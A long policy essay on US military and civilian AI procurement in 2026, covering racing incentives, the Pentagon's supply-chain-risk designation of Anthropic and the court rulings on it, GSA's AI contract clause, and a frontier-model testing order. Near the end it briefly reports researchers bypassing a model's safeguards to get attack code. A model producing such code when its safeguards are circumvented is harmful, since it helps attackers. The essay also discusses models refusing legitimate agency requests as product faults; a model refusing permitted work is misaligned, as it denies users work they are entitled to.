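In January 2026 the Pentagon announced an "AI Acceleration Strategy" and promised "American Military AI Dominance" in the title of the press release. The strategy set the 30-day target for giving military users the latest models.

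That target counts from public release, so it rewards a supplier that can get a finished model through the Pentagon's approvals quickly, but it does not directly require anyone to release sooner. It also leaves officials less time to test the model themselves and to learn from problems other customers find, so a developer that relied on the Pentagon to catch its mistakes would be taking a bigger risk than before.

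Officials also measure success in ways that favour speed. When the Pentagon announced its classified agreements in May, it cited the number of people, prompts and agents on its chatbot portal, as Warren noted in her letter to the defence secretary. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the agreements would help the military "maintain an unfair advantage". According to Fortune (2026), the department wrote on X in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and wanted a diverse set of tools to achieve "true decision superiority".

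The rival in this language is usually another country. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described officials who privately thought the United States was 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence and credited Anthropic with much of that lead. A lead that short could justify hurrying, but in the 2013 model a leader can also use its lead to take precautions, and 6 to 12 months is longer than a developer usually spends testing a model before release.

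None of this shows that developers changed their behavior. No public document appears to link shorter testing or an earlier release to a government award. Companies would have good reason to keep such a document private, so the lack of a public one is only weak evidence that awards had no such effect.

Warren's letter comes closer to direct evidence. It cites a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose. If so, officials were using competition between suppliers to weaken one supplier's limits on use. But that pressure affects how customers may use a model, not how much its developer spends making it safe.

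### What the companies changed

Three leading developers have loosened their own rules since the military market opened.

OpenAI went first, in January 2024, when it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. It said the old wording left it unclear whether the policy allowed some national security work that it considered beneficial, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The change came about 17 months before its Pentagon agreement.

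Google followed in February 2025, five months before its own agreement, by deleting a list of things it would not build, such as weapons, from its AI principles. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

Both changes made it easier to sell to the military, and both companies said more or less openly that they wanted to do this work. Neither change is racing in the sense used here, because a company can decide to sell to an army and still test its models for just as long.

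Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind a model's dangerous abilities. The replacement includes regular risk reports, review by outside experts in some cases, and a roadmap of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes this as the last step in a gradual retreat. In October 2024, an earlier version had already replaced some numerical thresholds with looser descriptions. SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 soon afterwards, and to 1.7 in October 2025.

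Anthropic probably did not weaken its safety rules to please the Pentagon, although the change came three days before the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude. That week the company was refusing to give up its two limits on military use, which the Pentagon was complaining about. If it had been trying to please the Pentagon, it would probably have started with those limits.

Private competition is a better explanation. In the month of the change, Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors, 150 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Its public filing in October also supports this explanation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and found a claim in it that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. Weeks earlier, its chief executive,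 Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing for slower development of the most advanced models, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

The head of a leading developer thinks the field should slow down, but his company won't do so alone. That is very close to what Armstrong and colleagues described. Ordinary shareholders are unlikely to be forcing the pace, because they have little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust without a financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

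Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) make the general version of this argument in *Beyond Monoliths*. They write that developers expect the best general model to capture most of the market, which gives them a reason to test too little, report too few of the risks and release sooner. It is a position paper, and several of its authors work for Martian, which sells software for choosing between models, so they have a commercial interest in a market with many suppliers. Still, their account fits Anthropic's actions better than one based on government contracts does.

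### Would a less open market be safer?

If competition causes racing, having fewer competitors might reduce it. Entrenchment would then be good for safety, even though it is bad for prices and choice. A supplier that expects to keep its government customers has more room to delay a release than one that could lose them next month.

This holds up to a point in the contest. Suppose officials are so used to the incumbent that, with equal products, it would win the public contract of 40 three times out of four. Extra capability effort then changes either firm's chance of winning by less, so each spends 57.5 on capability instead of 60, and safety is 42.5 instead of 40. If the government gave the incumbent the contract without a competition, safety would return to 50.

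But companies can anticipate entrenchment. Suppose the first award effectively decides who gets three yearly contracts of 40. In the first year, firms compete for 320 (the three contracts plus the usual 200 of private business), and safety drops to 20. In each of the next two years, they compete only for the private business, and safety is 50. Average safety is 40, the same as if they had competed for each contract separately. Entrenchment has only moved the racing to the first year, which is worse if one year of very low safety does more damage than three years of moderately low safety.

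Agents and classified systems are each opening a new contest, and companies that saw the winners of the chatbot contest keep their position would compete harder for the next one. This weakens the argument that the government might as well accept entrenchment and benefit from less racing because the early contest for chatbots is already over.

The two models give opposite results for the effect of adding developers. In the 2013 model, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% when enmity is 1 and no team knows its own or any other team's capability. In the contest with a public contract, adding a third firm raises each firm's safety effort from 40 to about 47, because each firm has less chance of winning and so less reason to spend on capability.

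The difference is in who bears the consequences of carelessness. A team in the 2013 model suffers from its own low safety only if it wins, so a team that expects to lose has little reason to be careful. A firm in the contest gives up the value of safety whether it wins or loses. The contest seems closer to today's market, in which companies that aren't in first place still have millions of users and would be blamed for an accident. The 2013 model seems closer to a race to build a system so powerful that the first developer to build it wins outright. Even in the contest, a third firm adds another place where an accident could happen.

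Opening government purchasing to more companies also doesn't necessarily create more developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would compete for private customers even if the government bought nothing. Reflection might be an exception if a Pentagon agreement helps it raise the money to build a frontier model.

A buyer with alternatives can also punish a careless supplier by switching, though neither model includes this. An agency that can't switch has no good way to respond if its supplier starts testing less. But a buyer can use the same alternatives against a supplier that is more careful than the buyer would like, as Pentagon officials reportedly hoped to do with Anthropic. Whether an open market makes AI safer therefore depends a great deal on how careful the buyer wants its suppliers to be.

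For now, the safety case for tolerating entrenchment is weak, mainly because government sales are such a small part of the business. If the public contract is worth 1% of the private prize, having an incumbent that would win it three times out of four raises each firm's safety effort by about an eighth of a unit, from 49.5 to 49.6. That gain is too small to justify the higher prices and smaller choice that come with lock-in. The argument should be reconsidered if a government became the main customer for the most advanced models, for example by paying for their development.

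## What happened when a supplier refused to drop its safety limits?

By May 2026, Pentagon officials had been arguing with Anthropic for about eight months and reportedly hoped that new agreements with its rivals would change its mind. Most of the facts are settled because the emails and memos from the dispute went before the federal court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco. The fullest account is that court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

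### Two limits on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic got clearance for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision.

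Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what Pentagon staff asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it.

Anthropic limited Claude's use in autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. For its limit on surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

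In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in a memo to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. They had 180 days to do this, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). In the same memo, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

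### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, since the second implied that the government needed a product the first treated as too dangerous to use.

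Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal paperwork came afterwards and rested on a four-page memo dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also objected to the company's limits, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and an executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation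 as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". That same week the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that proved too short for some classified systems.

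### Refusing to buy and declaring a risk

The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without a designation by ending its agreement with Anthropic, letting it expire or ordering from another company. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Nobody in the litigation disputes that the Pentagon can choose its own AI.

A designation also restricts what other companies buy. A defence contractor that had built Claude into a product for the Pentagon would have to remove it, even if the Pentagon had never dealt with Anthropic directly. The designation also labels the supplier a danger to national security, which other customers will notice. The California judge, Rita Lin, described this as the difference between contractual power, which any customer has, and sovereign power, which only a government has.

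| Government action | Who had to stop using or buying Claude | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | The Pentagon itself | Not challenged |
| President's order of February 27 | All federal agencies | Blocked in California |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any company doing business with the military, even for unrelated work | Blocked in California; the government conceded it had no basis in statute |
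| Designation under a 2011 defence law | Suppliers of national security systems | Set aside in California, August 27 |
| Designation under a 2018 procurement law | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Upheld in Washington, September 25 |

In June 2026 the president issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on ending contracts with companies that act against its AI policies. Because ending a contract is a use of contractual power, the California ruling leaves the government broad freedom to do so, but not to silence a critic. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. The lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no, and Lin wrote that the Supreme Court had already settled the matter. Using the memorandum against a company that refuses a contract term is therefore probably easier to defend in court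 than using it against one that complains in public.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth used two laws, one from 2011 and one from 2018, and Congress assigned challenges under them to different courts. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the 2011 law applies narrowly to the Pentagon, while the 2018 law covers federal procurement generally, and challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

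Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The 2011 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on a contract term does not fit that description. The government also stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

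By contrast, the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), came from the same three judges who later heard the full case. MeriTalk reported that they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war.

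On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by 2 to 1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon would always need new versions.

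Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean something deceptive because the law lists it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

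The two courts disagree less about the statutes than their rulings suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's views on AI policy. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that the threat came only after the argument became public.

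Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view on this, because he tied the threat to the contract term, not to anything Anthropic had said. The breadth of the restrictions that followed supports Lin's view, because a dispute over a term in Pentagon contracts doesn't explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold boots to the army couldn't use it for payroll.

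On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

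### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called it "rushed". OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" as the starting point. The agreement's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons refer to laws and Pentagon policies as they stood when OpenAI signed, whereas Anthropic had wanted the contract itself to ban the two uses.

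Tillipman argues that the main difference is who interprets the limits. If the limit is to obey the law, the government decides what the law allows when it uses the model, and a company that disagrees usually has to argue about it afterwards.

OpenAI tightened the wording within days, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees in support of Anthropic's position. Under the new text, the Pentagon will not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Because of that word, the ban might not cover information about Americans that the system picks up while doing something else. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

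OpenAI's technical controls are stronger than its contract wording. OpenAI says the model runs only in the cloud and that the company controls the safety filters and can update them. Employees with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI could therefore block a forbidden request as it arrived. Tillipman calls these controls possibly the most meaningful protection available, at least on paper. Anthropic's terms were stricter, but it had no way to know if the Pentagon broke them.

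OpenAI's safeguards may not last. No outsider has seen the whole contract, and it is unclear whether the company or the government would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful use. Hegseth's January memo told officials to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work, which can be read to cover filters as well as contract terms. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". That makes the safeguards depend on OpenAI staying ahead of its rivals.

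The Pentagon's stated fear of interference also can't fully explain why it treated the two companies so differently. It called Anthropic a risk partly because the company might interfere during an operation, which Anthropic could not do, and then signed with OpenAI, which says it keeps live control over its filters. Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or had terms that prevent a sudden cutoff.

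Less is known about the other companies in the Pentagon's May agreements. All accepted "lawful operational use", but without the contract text it is unclear whether Google or SpaceX kept technical controls. Altman predicted that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". This was a competitor's guess, but Hegseth also said other suppliers had not raised Anthropic's concerns.

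The clause may spread beyond the military. By March, GSA had proposed a similar one for civilian contracts. It would prohibit an AI system from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's sales suffered quickly. The company said in court evidence that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members were ending contracts and freezing partnerships.

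Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has already cost it billions, though Anthropic had a reason to stress its losses in court.

The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her March order had suspended the widest measures. She was right that no one can tell from that growth what a full ban would have done. But the D.C. Circuit never suspended the narrower designation, and Anthropic kept growing while it was in force.

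The March order also helps explain how civilian agencies' use of Claude could grow so much after the president told them to drop it.

The September ruling may have restored some of the pressure. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, a step the designation does not require. For a company with a large Pentagon contract, removing Claude everywhere may be cheaper than proving that none of its defence work uses Claude.

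Some people rewarded Anthropic's refusal. The boycott of OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The employees' support may help Anthropic recruit, but it doesn't show that anyone changed jobs.

### Limits on use and safety in the model

According to the court record, Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes step in, and has customers agree to a usage policy. The Pentagon's demand targeted the usage policy. Claude Gov's safeguards already did less than the commercial ones, recording risk scores that Anthropic could not see.

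Safety investment goes into the model itself, while a usage policy costs almost nothing to write. A developer could accept "any lawful use" and still spend heavily on testing, or ban every military use and hardly test at all. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping a usage limit, but nothing in the record shows that it asked the company to spend less on safety or release models sooner.

Anthropic's limit on weapons came from its training and testing, and Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals reflected how its models behave and fail. If a company can lose its government business by acting on a bad test result, it has a little less reason to run the test.

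The D.C. Circuit majority based its finding of risk partly on Anthropic's power to shape Claude during training, which is also how every developer makes a model safer. Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models" stopping unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail. On that reading, training a model to refuse some lawful requests might count as manipulating it, even if the developer did so openly and for good reasons. The government doesn't appear to have used the law against another developer in this way. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, describes the ruling as a source of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

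Refusals can also be faults in the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. A buyer that complains about such refusals is asking for a better product, and fixing them doesn't necessarily make the model less safe.

### A buyer's right or a punishment?

The Pentagon has a strong case for insisting on full use of what it buys. Elected officials and their appointees, not software companies, answer for military decisions. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time, but no commander would want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses, and that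 Lin had underrated this uncertainty. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, supported the government in the case.

The Pentagon also said it didn't want to do either of the two things that Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, and that the Pentagon had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice. But it may have worried about borderline cases, or that the next supplier would ask for more limits.

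These arguments justify buying from someone else, but not telling the Pentagon's contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, an order that the government's own lawyers did not defend. The 2018 designation is a harder case, because Claude could have come back into Pentagon systems through a contractor's product. The majority accepted that a clean break was simpler than examining every use by every contractor. However, Michael's "very close" email suggests he would have kept Claude in those systems if the wording had suited him.

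Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and risking a designation. The threat of designation is probably a bigger deterrent than losing the contract, because government sales are a small share of a frontier developer's revenue and a designation can also affect its business with private customers. Still, it is hard to find a company that changed its terms because of what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI was already negotiating when Hegseth announced the designation, and its only known change afterwards was to add limits, under pressure from its users and staff.

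## Can conditions of purchase make developers invest more in safety?

The Pentagon used a contract term to try to remove Anthropic's limits on military use. A government could also use contract terms to demand more safety work, by refusing to buy from developers that skip it or by favouring those that do more. Whether this would change developers' behaviour depends on what the condition measures and how much business is at stake.

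### A minimum or a score

A buyer can set a minimum that every bidder must meet, or give higher scores to bidders that do more. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, calls these a "floor" and a "discriminator". She thinks the discriminator is often more powerful at first, because suppliers adapt to it before anyone announces a requirement. It can also become a floor later.

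A minimum safety standard makes the least careful suppliers improve, but a developer whose model already meets it wins no extra sales by testing for another month. Scoring bids on safety can reward every improvement, but only if safety counts for enough. Suppose an agency gives 70 points for performance, 20 for price and 10 for safety. A developer holds back its newest model for more testing and bids with an older one that it has tested thoroughly. It might gain 3 points on safety but lose 6 on performance, which would lower its total score. If the agency gave 50 points for performance and 30 for safety, the same choice would gain 9 points and lose about 4.

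A condition also can't make a developer give up more than the sale is worth to it. Government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, or at most about $670 million a year. If delaying a model by a month cost the company 1% of its annual revenue, the delay would cost at least as much as losing every government customer for a year. Government conditions are therefore more likely to get developers to do cheap safety work, such as running a fixed set of tests, than to make them delay a release for long. The conditions would achieve much more if private customers also adopted them, as in the contest where safety rises sharply only when every buyer takes it into account.

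### Disability access and contractor cybersecurity

Private customers did copy one federal condition. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and suppliers had to document how well their products met the standard. According to Tillipman, other public bodies and large companies then started asking for the same documents. Suppliers found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, so the rule made commercial products more accessible too.

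Tillipman doesn't measure how much more accessible software became, and suppliers had other reasons to improve accessibility, such as serving customers with disabilities. Her explanation is plausible, but it may not apply as well to AI safety. An outsider can check accessibility, for instance by filling in a form with a screen reader. Accessibility also rarely makes a product worse for other users, while a filter that blocks dangerous requests will block some legitimate ones too. A developer might therefore keep two versions. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, and the government's version had the weaker safeguards.

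The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how long a condition of purchase can take to come into force. The programme, which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information, grew out of a 2010 executive order. Contractors' objections narrowed it and delayed it for years, but the Pentagon now enforces it through a standard contract clause. Like FedRAMP, it went roughly from guidance to a practical necessity to law. Tillipman's account shows that such conditions can last, but not whether they made contractors harder to hack. A similar delay would be a bigger problem for AI, since developers would replace their models several times before the condition took effect.

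### GSA's AI clause

GSA moved much faster, publishing a draft AI clause in March 2026, revising it in June and bringing the final version into force on October 19. It used a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Officials may also add the clause to existing contracts.

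According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, agents and office tools that handle government data and have a language model as a material feature. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. GSA planned to add the clause to its catalogue in November. Because the clause is part of GSA's own regulation, it doesn't automatically apply to agreements that the Pentagon signs itself.

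The March draft would probably have discouraged some safety work. Its ban on refusals based on a supplier's own policies seemed to cover the controls around the model, though it wouldn't have required retraining the model. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, pointed out that a supplier may block some medical or legal questions because it expects the model to be confidently wrong. Keeping those refusals could have broken the ban, but removing them could have made it harder to meet the draft's separate demand for truthful answers. Will's account of the final clause doesn't mention the ban, but according to Wiley, the clause still overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it.

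The June draft was friendlier to suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists its additions, including protection for trade secrets, a chance to fix problems before GSA ends a contract for cause, and a cap on the cost of removing a system. Robles's *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026) reports that contractors still wanted changes. The final version mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and calls instead for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and open about uncertainty.

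| Term in the final clause | Whom it mainly protects | Likely effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Government may test for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" | Buyer | Could reward it, if the results affect orders |
| Supplier must report weakened safeguards within seven days | Buyer | Discourages cuts, but doesn't reward improvements |
| Government may suspend use at any time | Buyer | Small, except where the supplier depends on the contract |
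| Supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Buyer | Small |
| Supplier's liability for removal costs stops at 25% of the order | Supplier | Almost none |

The seven-day rule is the closest thing in the clause to an incentive for safety. It requires suppliers to tell agencies about material changes that weaken a model's safety guardrails, increase its bias or make it perform worse. This would apply, for example, if a developer loosened its filters to please private customers. However, suppliers get no reward for adding safeguards. The rule also might not cover a new model with the same safeguards but much greater abilities, even though it could be more dangerous.

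The supplier also judges for itself whether a change is material, and it has a reason not to report one because doing so could lead to a suspension. The False Claims Act counters this incentive by letting the government recover triple damages for false claims and by encouraging whistleblowers to come forward.

The testing right could do more, but GSA doesn't have to use it, and none of the terms Will describes rewards a good result with more business. The March draft also let the government keep its testing methods and data secret, and a developer can't easily invest in safety without knowing what the government means by it. Tillipman accepts that publishing a full test invites suppliers to train for it, but wants the government to define its criteria and give suppliers a chance to fix failures.

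Putting ideology in the same list makes this worse. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could use it to reject suppliers. That would give developers a reason to spend effort avoiding political offence instead of preventing harm.

The June draft let the government suspend use of a model only until the supplier had fixed the model's performance problems. The final clause drops that limit. This probably changes little for the new OneGov deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, because they have no minimum purchase.

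The 25% cap applies only to the cost of decommissioning, or taking the system out, after the government has ended the order for cause. It does not limit the supplier's liability in general. The supplier would pay at most $250,000 of that cost on a $1 million order, and about 12 cents on an order for Gemini at 47 cents. So when a nearly free tool is deeply embedded in an agency's work, the agency pays for almost all of the removal, even if the supplier was at fault.

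### Open models

GSA's June draft could have shut out many open models, which anyone can download and run. It required contractors to pass obligations down to the companies behind the AI they used, and the publisher of a free model may have no contract with anyone. Nvidia told GSA that this would exclude such publishers from government work. Palantir objected that platform providers would be responsible for models they can't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

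Under the final clause, obligations pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA also doesn't require contractors to pass the rules on foreign ownership and control down to "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code, training data and weights (the numbers the model learned in training). This exception doesn't cover "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code or data.

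This is a reasonable way to treat supply-chain risk, because an outsider can inspect a fully open model much more thoroughly. But openness has little to do with how safely a model behaves. A developer could qualify as fully open without testing for dangerous behaviour, and even careful testing would not qualify a developer that keeps its training data private.

### The order on covered frontier models

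On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or help with cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release may come later.

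Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using that section to create a licensing requirement. Tillipman reports that an earlier draft set the access period at 90 days, and that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after technology leaders objected.

The designation is based on what a model can do, not on how careful its developer was. Tillipman compares it to a risk label. But the order also directs officials to help agencies and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so the label could help a developer sell its model. That would reward developers for building models that are good at hacking. The 30 days of access might still improve safety if officials found weaknesses and the developer fixed them.

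The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director, who both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using government-funded research centres as outside assessors. Unlike the assessors that companies pay for a FedRAMP review, these centres don't depend on money from AI developers.

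Officials had until August 1 to finish the tests and the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was complete but declined to release it. The government has classified the tests and thresholds but not the framework, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

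The secrecy favours the companies that saw the draft, because a newcomer can't read the framework and design its safety work around it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models are exempt, although officials have said this could change. The exemption spares small open developers a review, but anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. It is also unclear which companies are taking part. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, a senior NSA official said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't name the participants.

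### Could purchasing make it compulsory?

Tillipman argues that the government can use its position as a customer to make the framework compulsory without a licensing law. Congress could write participation into procurement law, as it did with Section 508. The president could order participation, and officials could turn the order into regulations and contract clauses. An individual agency could also give a better rating to developers that take part.

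Purchase conditions could affect developers that never sign a government contract. A company that sells an AI tool to an agency might have to promise that the model inside it had gone through the review, and would then demand the same promise from the model's developer. Tillipman expects agencies to rely on the government's assessment because few can judge a model's hacking ability themselves and no official wants to have chosen the model behind a major incident.

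Officials pressured developers that summer mainly through powers other than purchasing. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an article by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains the export restrictions that the Commerce Department put on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on June 12. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to write code for attacking software. Commerce told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, and gave it about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

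Commerce lifted the restrictions almost 20 days later. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. It also agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release and to set aside computing power for joint research.

This is better evidence than anything in the purchasing record that a government can make a developer do safety work. But the pressure came from losing every customer for those two models, not from losing government sales. The work's safety value is also disputable, since Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated.

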